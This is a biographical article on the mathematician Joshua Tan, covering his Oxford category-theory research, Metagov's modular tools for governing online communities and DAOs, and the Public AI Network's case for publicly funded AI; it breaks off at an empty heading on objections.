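# Joshua Tan: mathematics at Oxford, Metagov and the campaign for public AI

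## Education, mathematical research and present posts

Joshua Tan, who also publishes as Joshua Z. Tan, is an Oxford-trained mathematician and computer scientist. He works on the governance of online communities and artificial intelligence. He co-founded Metagov, a nonprofit research collective that studies and builds tools for online self-governance, and he helps lead the movement for public AI. Its supporters want AI systems that anyone can use, that the public ultimately controls, and that are funded in a way that keeps them public goods. As of 2026, he also holds the top technical post at Current AI, a nonprofit for public-interest AI.

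Several other researchers share his name. The speaker page *Joshua Tan* at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, gives the Metagov co-founder's handle as "joshuaztan", which connects him with the middle initial Z.

### From art history to Oxford

In *Joshua Tan*, a profile by Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (Stanford PACS), Tan says he originally studied art history. The profile lists him as a graduate of Yale and New York University but doesn't give his subjects. The Org, a commercial directory of company staff, lists his Yale degree as a BA in Ethics, Politics and Economics in its entry *Joshua Tan*. Neither Stanford nor Harvard confirms this, but if it is right, he had probably stopped studying art history before he graduated.

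The evidence for New York is a little better, because it seems to be in his own words. CypherHunter, a directory of people and projects in cryptocurrency, carries under the title *Joshua Tan* a first-person biography from his student years. In it Tan writes that he took a master's in pure mathematics at NYU's Courant Institute, where he worked on applications of geometry and topology to artificial intelligence. (Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending.)

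He then went to Oxford for a doctorate in computer science. His entry on nLab, a wiki where mathematicians write about category theory and related subjects, dates from December 2018 or earlier and names Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke as his supervisors. Abramsky and Coecke founded Oxford's Quantum Group, according to the University of Oxford's *Quantum Group* page. The group's interests extended well beyond physics, and a student who wanted to apply abstract mathematics to machine learning would have fitted in. The theses in the University of Oxford's *Quantum Group Theses* deal with quantum circuits, the meaning of sentences, game theory and, in one master's dissertation of 2018, the paradoxes of time travel.

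Tan's thesis is missing from that list, which Oxford last updated on 17 November 2025, and none of his profiles gives its title or date. The omission is no reason to doubt the degree, because his profiles at Harvard's Ash Center and Berkman Klein Center both record a completed Oxford PhD and a postdoc there, and the list, which draws partly on one that Coecke kept, may be incomplete. The date of the degree remains unclear. Tan was still a doctoral student when Cambridge University Press wrote an undated note on him and Coecke, after Coecke had become an emeritus professor and joined the company Cambridge Quantum.

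According to Stanford PACS, Tan held an entrepreneurial fellowship in MIT's mathematics department and a visiting fellowship at Princeton. The Ash Center says the Princeton fellowship was in computer science. Before finishing his doctorate, he was also a practitioner fellow at Stanford, based at the Digital Civil Society Lab according to the Ash Center. He has taught at Harvard's law school and Carnegie Mellon's policy school. At least some of his Harvard teaching was as an assistant on "Governing Virtual Worlds", a seminar by the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Metagov traces its beginnings in 2019 to that class.

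### Category theory and sheaves

The Ash Center says Tan mainly uses two branches of mathematics, category theory and sheaf theory.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to C, the two compose into an arrow from A to C. In a chain of three or more arrows, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one composes first, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. The objects might be sets and the arrows functions, or the objects might be types of data and the arrows programs that turn one type into another. A category theorist describes an object entirely by the arrows into and out of it, not by what it contains. This appeals to designers of large systems because they can reason about how parts fit together without examining the inside of each part. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), a doctoral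 thesis, demonstrates the approach at length. The papers behind it use category theory to reformulate graph neural networks and gradient-based learning, the repeated small corrections by which a neural network improves.

Sheaf theory deals with a narrower problem, how to get from local information to global information. For example, one weather station might record the temperature every hour from six to nine in the morning, while a second station at the same spot records it from eight to eleven. Both records include eight and nine. If they agree at both hours, they combine into exactly one record from six to eleven. If the first has 14 degrees at eight and the second has 17, no single record fits both.

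Formally, a sheaf F assigns to each region U a set F(U) of possible data. For each smaller region V inside U, it also has a restriction map from F(U) to F(V), which discards whatever lies outside V. The gluing condition applies to regions U₁, U₂ and so on that together cover U. If each Uᵢ has a piece of data sᵢ in F(Uᵢ), and every two pieces sᵢ and sⱼ restrict to the same data where Uᵢ and Uⱼ overlap, then exactly one s in F(U) restricts to every sᵢ.

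Computers handle gluing well. *Sheaves, Cosheaves and Applications* (2013), another doctoral thesis, describes it as a form of compression. To answer a question about a large space, one covers the space with small pieces, computes each piece separately and glues the answers together. This amounts to finding the kernel of a matrix, which is the set of inputs that the matrix sends to zero. In the weather example, the matrix subtracts one station's readings from the other's at eight and at nine. The two stations supply eight numbers and must agree at both of those hours, which leaves six free numbers, one for each hour from six to eleven.

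Tan's supervisor had already applied sheaves to physics. In *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011) used them to study a puzzle about quantum measurement. Temperature readings can be glued together whenever they agree where they overlap, but this is not always true of probabilities. In quantum experiments, the statistics for different sets of measurements can match wherever the sets overlap and still fit no single overall distribution. Physicists call this contextuality, which in sheaf terms is a failure to glue.

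Machine learning researchers have since also begun using sheaves. *Sheaf theory* (2025), an introduction for that audience, cites works that include sheaf-based neural networks for recommender systems and for federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data. These are designs for particular models, whereas Tan described his thesis work as aimed at the theory of learning itself.

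### Two problems in learning theory

In his biography on CypherHunter, Tan says he was trying these tools on two problems from computational learning theory for his thesis: the sample compression conjecture and how to measure diversity in boosting, a way of combining classifiers. The profile at Harvard's Ash Center confirms the tools but mentions neither problem, so this account of what he attempted comes only from the reposted CypherHunter biography.

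Learning theory starts from the question of whether a learner can approximately recover a hidden set that belongs to a known family of sets (Coregliano and Opich, 2026, *High-arity Sample Compression*). The learner sees a finite random sample of points and, for each, whether it lies in the hidden set. If some procedure can approximately recover every set in the family this way, the family is "probably approximately correctly" (PAC) learnable, meaning that with high probability the learner's guess is wrong on only a small share of new points.

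Sample compression means keeping a few labelled points from a sample, discarding the rest, and still being able to reconstruct the right label for every discarded point. This is possible for intervals on a line. One keeps the leftmost and rightmost of the sample points that lie inside the hidden interval, and guesses the interval between them. Every inside point in the sample falls within the guess and every outside point falls outside it, so two points are enough for a sample of any size.

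The sample compression conjecture generalises this. It uses the VC dimension of a family, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension two because they can pick out any subset of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one. The conjecture is that every family of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme whose size is at most a fixed multiple of that dimension.

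It matters because compression and learning are nearly equivalent. In *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*, David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) proved that learnability is equivalent to a form of compression for problems with many categories, where earlier work had mostly dealt with two. Coregliano and Opich extended one direction of the equivalence to product spaces, such as spaces of pairs of points, showing that a good enough compression scheme guarantees learnability there too.

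It is understandable that someone with Tan's training would use sheaves here, since a compression scheme recovers a whole labelling from a small part of it, and a sheaf assembles a whole from parts that agree. But the analogy is loose, because gluing needs pieces that cover the entire space, whereas a compression scheme has to fill in labels at points it no longer holds. A more basic obstacle was that learning theory is about random samples, and *Sheaves, Cosheaves and Applications* describes a theory of statistics for sheaves as still "wide open" in 2013. Anyone who brought sheaves to learning theory a few years later would probably have had to build some of that theory first.

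Tan's other problem concerned combinations of classifiers. Boosting trains a series of weak classifiers, each focused on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. Intuitively, the classifiers should differ. Suppose three classifiers each misclassify one of three cases. If their errors fall on different cases, the majority is always right, but if they all misclassify the same case, the vote is no more accurate than a single classifier. A diversity measure is meant to quantify this difference.

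The number does not reliably predict accuracy. Ivascu (2024), in *Diversity and generalisation error in classification ensembles*, notes that although an accurate ensemble should benefit from diverse members, some studies failed to find an effect of diversity on overall accuracy. There was, and still is, room for a better account of what sort of diversity helps, and a structural theory of how classifiers agree and disagree case by case could plausibly provide one.

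Tan appears to have published no result on either problem. In the same biography he announced a paper with Wistan Chou and Sokwoo Rhee on theoretical guarantees for cycle consistency, the requirement that translating something into another form and back returns the original. That paper does not seem to have come out either. On this evidence, his mathematical research has a clear motivation but has produced no public theorem in learning theory.

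### Editing

His editorial work is easier to document. Stanford PACS lists him as an executive editor of *Compositionality*, a peer-reviewed, open-access journal about how complex things arise from simpler parts, especially research that draws on category theory. He joined its executive team when the journal was new. He and Coecke also edit the Cambridge University Press series Elements in Applied Category Theory. These were unusual responsibilities for a doctoral student, and they put him near the centre of a small community that was trying to apply category theory outside pure mathematics. Neither Harvard profile mentions the editorial work, so he may have given some of it up.

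### Posts in late 2026

Tan is a policy fellow at Harvard's Ash Center for the academic year 2026–27, the most securely dated of his present positions. The Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, also has a page on him. The page is undated and lists no title for him at the center, so it is evidence of some connection but not of a fellowship.

Harvard's Ash Center lists Tan as interim chief technology officer of Current AI, while Berkman Klein, also at Harvard, leaves out "interim". The Berkman Klein page is undated, so it is unclear which description is later. The difference doesn't establish that he was promoted, since people often drop the word from short biographies. Current AI began at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 with more than $400 million in backing, according to a post shared that July by Tisné, an envoy for public-interest AI.

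At Stanford he leads Stanford AO, which the Ash Center describes as a cross between an incubator and a lab for autonomous organisations. In the announcement of its *Stanford AO Summit*, Stanford AO uses that term for anything from swarms of AI agents and vending machines to decentralised autonomous organisations, groups whose rules and funds run partly through programs on a blockchain. The summit was a workshop for researchers and builders on which management structures and business models work for such organisations, how to measure their performance, and when autonomy does harm. The organisers wrote that the theory and benchmarks were only beginning.

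Stanford AO belongs to Stanford OpenLab, part of the university's Department of Management Science and Engineering. OpenLab seats researchers from unrelated fields together, so a biologist might do ordinary biology alongside philosophers and mechanics. It measures success "in prototypes, not publications", which suits Tan fairly well, since he has published few theorems but worked on many projects.

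Tan was Metagov's research director until at least the autumn of 2025, but it is unclear whether he still is a year later. According to Metagov's history, he was founding executive director when the group became an independent nonprofit in January 2020. Eugene Leventhal succeeded him in 2023, first as interim director, and Liz Barry followed in 2024, while Tan stayed on in other roles. ENS-PSL, the Paris university that hosted a session on public AI on 11 February 2025, listed him on its page *Joshua Tan* as co-founder and research director, and Metagov called him "our Research Director" on Bluesky in September 2025. Metagov's *People* directory, which still gives his affiliation as Oxford, lists him as a board member instead. The Ash Center's page seems to combine two biographies, one in which he "previously" co-founded Metagov and another in which he is its co-founder and research director.

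The Ash Center adds that he leads "product and strategy at the movement for public AI", which also runs a service that people can use. His funders include public science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation and Britain's EPSRC, the Ford and Henry Luce foundations, and the foundations behind two blockchains, Ethereum and Optimism.

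## Metagov and the design of rules for online communities

Metagov grew out of the Harvard seminar on virtual worlds where Tan was a teaching assistant. He and Louis Kang, a guest lecturer, took the idea for a research group to Lessig, to Kang's mentor Joi Ito, and to another guest lecturer, the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi. According to Metagov, they first planned a collaboration between Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. Metagov became an independent nonprofit instead, and Tan, Kang, De Filippi and Lessig formed its first board. The Org dates the founding to August 2019, though Metagov confirms only the year.

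Metagov is short for "metagovernance". Its founders started from the observation that people in an online community can govern themselves only in ways the platform allows. Members of a forum can hold an election, but if the software gives every power to one administrator, the winner has no power unless the administrator grants it. Metagovernance covers these underlying rules, which determine what institutions users can build and how those institutions interact.

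### People and money

Metagov, which calls itself a laboratory, works more like a scholarly society. In an undated profile for funders, it reported nearly 900 online community members, 13 research directors and more than 100 public seminars. Many of the research directors hold university posts elsewhere and bring in grants for their own projects.

Metagov's income is modest. Its 2023 tax filing, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows contributions of about $63,000 in 2020, $104,000 in 2021, $509,000 in 2022 and $412,000 in 2023. In 2023 it spent $108,000 more than it took in. It had no employees, and about half of its spending went to independent contractors. Tan, then a director working around ten hours a week, received $51,599.

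Metagov received nearly half of its 2023 contributions in cryptocurrency. Its funders include the Ethereum Foundation, Aragon and ENS, which belong to the industry that Metagov studies and asks to adopt its standards. This is a reason to want outside evidence when Metagov reports that its projects have succeeded, though it doesn't discredit the research. Some of the money comes from elsewhere. *Metagov*, an entry in Cause IQ's directory of nonprofits, lists a $200,000 grant from the Henry Luce Foundation, for example.

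Tan's closest collaborators come from the social sciences and law. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, was president of Metagov's board in 2023. Seth Frey is a behavioural scientist in the communication department at the University of California, Davis. Frey previously worked at Disney Research, where he used video games and theme parks to study social behaviour, according to the programme for Tan and Frey's (2020) talk *Metagovernance*. Metagov's directory lists De Filippi at Harvard and the CNRS, France's national research centre.

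All three co-wrote the group's founding paper, "Modular Politics" (2020), with Tan and Amy X. Zhang, a computer scientist now at the University of Washington. Frey and Tan also worked together on a mathematical treatment of institutions, and Schneider's lab collaborated with Metagov on a version of Modular Politics for a video game. De Filippi and Tan wrote a 2021 paper with Michael Zargham and Jeff Emmett on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as a new kind of institution. They later joined the same working group on a common interface between DAOs and regulators at DAOstar, a standards body for DAOs.

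### Modular Politics

Tan and Frey told their audience in 2020 that most online communities lack the tools for things that offline groups do routinely, such as holding elections, limiting terms of office and hearing grievances. Usually, whoever starts an online group controls it and appoints the moderators, and members who object can complain or leave. Schneider calls this arrangement "implicit feudalism", also the title of the first chapter of his book *Governable Spaces* (2024).

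"Modular Politics" proposes that communities assemble their own forms of government from software components, rather than recommending one better form for all of them. Tan had already said in a January 2020 podcast interview that Metagov wanted people to "plug and play different kinds of social and computational mechanisms".

The idea owes a great deal to Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities share fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water. Her school breaks an institution down into "action situations". In each one, people in particular positions choose among the actions open to them, using the information they have, and the rules determine the outcome of their choices. Described this way, a forum usually mixes democracy with other forms of government. One person might decide alone what counts as spam, while a committee hears appeals and all the members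 vote on the budget. If institutions do divide up like this, software could supply the pieces separately.

The paper sets four aims for such software, and an invented example shows how they differ. In the example, moderators on a forum can remove posts, and posters have a week to appeal. An appeal component receives the post and the moderator's reason and passes both to a jury component. The jury component draws nine members at random, gives them three days to vote and returns either "restore" or "uphold". A final component carries out the decision.

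After a few months the jurors stop turning up, so the forum replaces the jury with a vote of all members. The system is modular, so the forum can do this without changing the moderators' powers, the one-week deadline or the last component. The vote takes in the same material as the jury did and returns one of the same two answers.

Expressiveness means the kit can represent a wide range of procedures, including juries, votes and arrangements nobody has tried yet. Portability would let a chat group on another platform install the forum's jury. Interoperability would let the two communities act on each other's decisions, so the chat group could, for example, suspend someone whose appeal the forum had rejected. All this requires different developers' components to fit together, so the paper called for an open standard.

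### Institutions as games

The proposal assumes that one can take institutions apart and recombine them without losing track of what they do. *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) develops a mathematical language for this. Tan was one of four authors who contributed equally. His Oxford thesis was also mainly about compositionality.

Game theorists describe a situation by its players, their choices and the payoff each player receives. The description grows quickly as players are added. Three farmers with two choices each produce eight possible outcomes, and a fourth player with two choices raises the number to sixteen. Frey and colleagues used "open games", which have inputs and outputs like pieces of software. A modeller can connect them in sequence or side by side, swap one for another of the same type, or let the result of one game determine which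 game comes next. The method draws on category theory, which guarantees that a correctly connected set of open games is itself an open game.

They applied it to a carbon market with four stages and to a model of how a decision-maker chooses whether to pay a worker wages or by the piece. The most useful case for community rules was irrigation in Nepal, where Ostrom and others had compared hundreds of small systems. Farmers near the head of a canal can take so much water that those at the tail get too little.

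In the simplest version, three farmers draw in turn on ten units of water. Each can "crack" the gate and take two units, or "flood" the field and take five. If everyone cracks the gate, each farmer gets two units but could get five by flooding, so each has a reason to switch. If everyone floods, the first two farmers use up all the water, and the third can't gain by cracking the gate instead. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

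Frey and colleagues then tried adding a monitor, who takes a share of the farmers' water as pay, and a penalty for flooding. With the pay rate at 0.2 and the penalty at 0.7, the last farmer gets 1.6 by opening the gate slightly and only 0.5 by flooding. Restraint is then an equilibrium as long as the monitor does the work, which the monitor has a reason to do. No single mechanism could stabilise fair sharing; it took a careful combination of incentives, and the fairer versions also involved more strategic decisions that affected one another.

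This result supports Modular Politics by showing that one can build and compare institutions from parts, but it also shows that a part which works in one community may do nothing in another that lacks the parts it depends on. The model covers a single season, whereas real farmers meet again every year and can punish or forgive each other. Frey and colleagues acknowledged this limit and claimed no new solutions to games. Their advance was a way of representing large games that made them easier to write down, alter and compare.

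### Swapping parts in working software

Several tools put parts of the programme into practice. *PolicyKit* (2020) describes software that lets a community vote on its own rules. An administrator must first give the software permission to act on the platform, and could presumably withdraw it later. The community starts with one rule, that a majority must approve any change to the rules, and the software carries out whatever passes.

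Modpol, from Schneider's lab, brings Modular Politics to Minetest, a game in which players build worlds from blocks. Players form groups within groups, each with its own rules, and choose which modules their members can use. The University of Colorado Boulder (2022) suggested that Modpol could organise a team or "govern an anarchist castle". According to the Media Economies Design Lab, developers can adapt it to any platform that uses the programming language Lua for extensions. This is much narrower portability than the 2020 paper proposed.

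The Metagov Gateway is designed to cover more of the internet. It gives programmers one interface to forums, chat services and blockchains, so that a vote on one platform can trigger an action on another. A Metagov project list includes Tan and Zhang under the project. Metagov's documentation calls the Gateway a prototype.

*Building net-native agreement systems* (Tan and Miller 2022) is the best test of whether the parts are interchangeable. It divides the life of an agreement into six stages. A new employee, for example, negotiates by email (authoring), signs a contract (registration) and starts work (execution). If the employer stops paying, the worker sues (appeal), produces the signed contract (authentication) and gets a court order for the money (enforcement). Tan and Miller wrote a software library, Agreement Engine, in which each stage is a separate process, and built two demonstrations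 with it.

One, Scarce Knowledge, let people pledge money for an essay they wanted someone to write, and contacted the author once pledges passed $500. The other was a Twitter bot. Two users could register an agreement by tweeting at it and later reply "upheld" or "broken". If their answers differed, they could change them. The bot closed the case only when the answers matched, so a dispute could stay open indefinitely.

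Tan and Miller then considered replacing the first stage of one demonstration with the first stage of the other. The code made this difficult, although it was easy in theory because both stages produce an agreement. The bot identified each agreement by the tweet that started it and required everything afterwards to happen in replies, while Scarce Knowledge had to collect information from a website, private messages and email. They concluded that processes were "not as hot-swappable as we would like to think". Their solution was to standardise the connections between stages in later versions, even if programmers lost some freedom.

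Better connections would solve the technical part of this, but the invented forum would still have another problem. Suppose the moderator removed a post because it contained someone's home address. Nine jurors can look at it in private, whereas a vote of all members shows the address to everyone. The software would allow the vote to replace the jury because both components accept the same input and return the same answers. Whether the replacement is safe depends on who sees the post, which the interface doesn't specify.

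### What communities write down

Metagov has also collected documents that online groups use to govern themselves. Its database Govbase links communities to the tools they use, their bylaws and notable incidents, such as the dispute over Gamergate on Wikipedia. Other tables break down the code of DAOs into individual functions and settings. Metagov lists Tan as a contributor, along with Lucia Korpas, Zargham of the engineering firm BlockScience, and others. Because anyone can submit an entry, Govbase is more useful for finding examples than for judging how common a practice is.

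Tan, Langenkamp and colleagues studied DAOs more closely in *The Constitutions of Web3* (2024). They analysed 25 constitutions from, by their count, 19 organisations, so some presumably had more than one document. They chose constitutions for variety and didn't try to cover the biggest DAOs, many of which had no obvious constitution. They sorted what they found into goals, values and rights.

The most common goals were to create technology, spread it and build a community around it. Prominent values included "open", "inclusive", "free" and "decentralization", though each could mean different things in different documents. Rights were more precise and included making proposals, voting, vetoing, keeping one's identity private, being free from harassment and leaving, usually with one's assets. Tan and colleagues suggested that rights are more uniform partly because a smart contract, a program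 that runs on a blockchain, can enforce a right only if someone has stated it exactly. Another explanation is that several communities had copied the template of one DAO, 1Hive.

Tan and colleagues drew on these documents, and on interviews with people who had drafted some of them, to recommend that constitutions be digital, amendable, short, expository and early. More than half the community should be willing to read the text, so it should not be thirty pages of legal prose. They published a template with room for five articles.

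Tan and colleagues left the detailed rules and procedures out of their analysis, partly because many of the young communities were still changing them. The study is therefore good evidence of what DAOs say they stand for, but it can't show how they make decisions. The researchers listed what communities do under their constitutions as a subject for future work.

### A common standard for DAOs

DAOstar has come closest to the open standard that "Modular Politics" called for, though its aim is much smaller. By its own account, the project, then called DAOstar One, began with a conversation at the 2021 MCON conference, where people from several DAO projects and Metagov realised that nobody had written a standard for DAOs. Tan was a founder and became its standards lead.

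The main standard is ERC-4824, at first called EIP-4824. Tan, Patka and colleagues (2022) proposed it in February 2022, with Tan as first-named author and Zargham as a co-author. A DAO that adopts it adds a function called daoURI, which returns the address of a file. According to Ethereum's *ERC-4824*, that file points to lists of the DAO's members and proposals, a log of its activity and a text describing its governance. Other software can then read all DAOs that adopt the standard in the same way.

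The standard makes descriptions of DAOs portable without changing their rules, so it is much easier to adopt than a new way of making decisions. A DAO can even adopt it without altering its existing contracts, by deploying a small separate contract that holds the address.

DAOstar One said it would judge its success partly by how many DAOs adopted the standard. In a later proposal to Unlock DAO, DAOstar said the standard had gained traction with the voting service Snapshot, the DAO frameworks Aragon and Moloch, and the lending service Aave, among others. It also reported a $100,000 grant from Optimism to promote adoption. DAOstar has elsewhere claimed more than 90 member organisations, including every major DAO framework.

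These are DAOstar's own claims, made while it was seeking adopters or money. Support from a framework is valuable because it can reach many DAOs at once, but it doesn't show how many of them publish the files. Metagov's guide for adopters, *EIP-4824*, says there are over 20,000 DAOs. In *Extend ENS DAO to EIP-4824*, Amandeep, Tan and Patka drafted a proposal for one of the best known, which governs the Ethereum Name Service, and the draft is still marked "pending". The standard has clearly interested the companies that make tools for DAOs, but it is unclear how widely DAOs have adopted it.

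### Rules without their communities

The main doubt about the programme, which would remain even if it were widely adopted, is that the rules Ostrom's farmers follow may work because of the farmers' circumstances. They share a canal, know each other and can't easily move their fields. A forum that copies their rules doesn't have those conditions, and its members can ignore a jury summons or leave.

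From April 2023, Tan and colleagues advised on parts of the constitution of Cardano, a large blockchain. From their advice, the drafters kept "digital" and "short", changed "expository" to "explanatory", and replaced "amendable" and "early" with "participatory" and "alignment". Amendment survived as part of "participatory". The drafters explained that they made these changes because people can simply leave a blockchain, whereas citizens are stuck with a national constitution unless they overthrow the government or flee. Cardano's constitution therefore had to give people reasons to stay, including economic ones.

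Tan and colleagues partly answer this doubt by arguing that smart contracts alone cannot govern a community, which also needs a written statement of what its members want and value. On this view, a template supplies the structure and each community has to fill in the substance. This is a sensible division of labour, and with it they accept that a portable template isn't enough. It remains unclear how a group with little trust or shared purpose would write a statement that its members then honour.

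There are a few signs of use beyond blockchains. In 2023 Metagov piloted Collective Voice, an extension that gives communities on the fundraising platform Open Collective control over which expenses to approve. The pilot shows that people were willing to try the tool, but not that they governed themselves better with it. To test that, someone would have to install the same component in many communities and track whether members used it, accepted decisions that went against them and kept it after the first serious dispute. None of the studies described here did this, although tools like PolicyKit and Modpol should make it fairly easy to try.

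## The Public AI Network and its argument

In 2023 Tan turned from online communities to AI. The problem was similar, because a few companies owned the most capable models and could change, reprice or withdraw them as they liked. He took up a remedy already called public AI. The Public AI Network's white paper (2024) credits the phrase to the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who used it in a June 2023 article. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) write that they and their colleague Henry Farrell were among the first to argue for the idea, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), which Tan co-wrote, cites an earlier, similar proposal, a 2019 newspaper article that argued AI was too important to leave to Google and Facebook and called for a public research consortium.

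### How the network formed

In the summer of 2023, Tan met Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project at DWeb Camp, an Internet Archive event in California. Each had been working separately on part of what became the network. According to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025), they met again that summer at a gathering called AI Palace to lay the groundwork for a white paper, and they opened a Slack workspace in the autumn.

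The Rockefeller Foundation began funding the coalition late that year. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, did much of the organising, including weekly meetings of the core members. Its director of emerging technologies, B Cavello, had heard about the project as a member of Metagov's board. By October 2025 the network had more than 350 members.

The listing for the Public AI Network's *Public AI Seminar* names Tan, also a founder, as its contact and as co-organiser with Cavello and Krasodomski of the think tank Chatham House. Speakers included the economist Diane Coyle, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson.

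On 14 August 2024 the network, Metagov and Aspen Digital held an invitation-only event with the Library of Congress for 79 people from more than 60 organisations. Tan asked Lessig, whose Harvard seminar he had helped teach, to give the keynote. In the recording Aspen Digital posted, Lessig said he would have to put hope aside. He thought there was little time before AI companies worked out how to make money. Once social media companies had found their business model in maximising engagement, he said, nobody could stop them from pursuing it.

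The Public AI Congress took place in Paris on 11 February 2025, as an official side event of the AI Action Summit. The programme for the Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress* (2025) scheduled ninety minutes, with Krasodomski as chair. Tan and his Metagov colleague Brandon Jackson were to speak alongside people from public or publicly funded bodies in Sweden, Germany, Switzerland, Spain and Finland. Several of these bodies train language models, so the network now included developers as well as advocates.

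Its influence is harder to measure. Aspen Digital reports that the idea has "breached containment" and counts over 20 references to the white paper in academic papers, reports and blog posts, a respectable but not large number for a year-old document. Aspen Digital also admits that it had trouble tracking what came out of its meetings.

### Governments as builders

The network's first academic statement was *An Alternative to Regulation*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University is the first of its four authors and Tan is the last. They define public AI as models that anyone can use and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. A country might run a chatbot as a public option alongside commercial ones, set up a national AI agency modelled on a health service, or support library-like organisations that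 help people use a variety of models.

Despite the title, Vincent and colleagues also present public AI as a complement to regulation. Their best argument is that an agency that builds and runs a model learns things it can't learn by writing rules for other people's models, and can use that knowledge when it regulates. They also argue that governments are experienced at choosing contractors, and that citizens can influence a public service more directly than the drafting of industry rules, which is usually left to specialists. They call this democratic input "built in", but public funding doesn't guarantee it. Taxpayers fund plenty of research computing without having any say in its use, and the paper leaves open whether input would mean hearings, votes or simply learning from how people use the model.

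The Public AI Network acknowledges a large risk that people will ignore public AI if it isn't at least competitive with private services. A failed public chatbot might still train officials and give scientists something to study, but it would not weaken private companies' hold on the market.

Most of the paper is a roadmap for machine learning researchers, with four groups of open problems.

- **Data.** Researchers need to settle how to protect privacy, and whether a public model may use copyrighted work more freely than a private one. They also need cheap ways to remove the influence of an improper document, since retraining a whole model to delete one item could cost a fortune.
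- **Partnerships.** A public model will fall behind unless it can use methods that companies have invented. Vincent and colleagues suggest borrowing from large open-source projects, where each company decides what to contribute and what to keep secret.
- **Engineering.** A public service may care more about giving everyone some level of service than about giving a consistent one. Its engineers would have to design a cheaper version that gets worse gradually under load without becoming unsafe.
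- **Misuse.** A public body can monitor how people use a model or govern how developers create it. The authors favour the second, partly because it is so hard to monitor models on private devices.

The last choice would not prevent all misuse. Careful training can limit what a model can do, but a service open to everyone will attract people who want to abuse whatever abilities remain. Its operators would probably have to watch for them, and citizens may be less willing to let a government read their conversations than to let a company do so.

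In return, researchers would get funding, common technical standards and access to the internals of very large models, which companies mostly withhold. But Vincent and colleagues write that transparency may conflict directly with safety for some models, and public auditors might then see more of them than the public does.

### What makes AI public

The 2024 white paper turned this proposal into a definition. It lists eight contributors, with Jackson first and Tan fourth, but doesn't specify who wrote each part. The network released it for the Library of Congress event and revised it that October.

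The definition has three parts. *Public access* means that everyone can use essential AI capabilities free or at cost. Publishing the code is often not enough, because people may lack money, a good connection or a model that works in their language. *Public accountability* means that the public has ultimate control. Developers must consult people from planning through maintenance, and some mechanism, such as a regulator or a citizens' assembly, must be able to make them change direction.

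The third part, *permanent public goods*, is about how to pay for building and running the system without giving the funders power to close it off later. The Public AI Network cites Twitter and Reddit as warnings, since people spent years building communities there before the owners began to restrict them for profit. It also says that without public computers to run a model for users, developers of public models have to release it as open source to make it available at all. Commercial hosts can then charge for access while the developers still depend on outside funding.

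This is why the network thinks terms like "open source AI" and "democratic AI" are inadequate. Each covers one good quality and leaves others to the developer. A company could publish a model and still decide alone how to train the next one, or survey its users and then ignore the answers. The network also says companies already use such terms for their own ends, and it expects them to do the same with "public AI". To guard against this, it insists on all three features at once.

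That works only if people can tell whether a project has the features, and the second is hard to check. The white paper lists the Swiss AI Initiative among its examples of public AI. Sanders and Schneier, who support the movement, found that the initiative's model Apertus was "isolated" from the public oversight that citizens expect of a water or electricity company, because its scientists wanted to keep control of their project. Public universities run the project with public money, but it isn't clear that the Swiss public has ultimate control of it.

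The white paper also relaxes the 2023 definition, which required public bodies to fund and govern the models. It says public ownership may not be feasible everywhere and allows for philanthropy, partnerships with companies and new corporate structures, provided that the funders can't take control. The looser definition includes nonprofits like Metagov, but it is harder to apply because a nonprofit answers to its board, which the public can't vote out.

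The network sorts possible projects into three types. Some would supply one ingredient of AI, such as computing power or data. Some would provide a complete service to compete with companies such as OpenAI. Others would do what the market neglects, such as giving free medical advice. In 2024 the network listed examples of public models and public computing programmes, but under complete public services it wrote "None, Yet".

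### Why open models need public money

Tan is the first author of the network's most developed argument. He presented it in July 2025 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, written with Vincent, Katherine Elkins and Magnus Sahlgren. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) expanded the argument for the main conference a year later, with four more authors.

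The Public AI Network's argument starts from the success of open-source software. A programmer with an ordinary computer can run a free program, fix it and pass the improved version on. Large AI models break this cycle because training one takes thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. The resulting file of numbers, the model's weights, does nothing until someone pays for computers to run it. Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Weights under a free licence come close to this, but an hour on a processor does not, since only one user can have it.

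Tan and colleagues compare the result to a library with free books and a catalogue so vast that readers must hire a private guide to find anything.

Companies with closed models also learn from how people use them. When people correct a chatbot or reject its answer, the company can train on those responses. The users of an open model are scattered among many hosts, which seldom share such data. Programmers who use commercial coding agents may even be improving the closed models, because the agents record how the programmers work. Many "open" models come from companies that publish the weights but not the training data, and that can stop publishing whenever they choose.

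They conclude from this that governments should pay to run and improve open models as well as to train them. They want accountable institutions to host the models, and private companies to make commitments on openness and safety. The premises about cost are hard to dispute for large models, though Tan and colleagues concede that smaller ones run on home computers and have improved enormously. The conclusion also depends on the premise that companies won't keep supplying good open models cheaply, and most of the objections Tan and colleagues consider are about that premise.

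### Objections and replies

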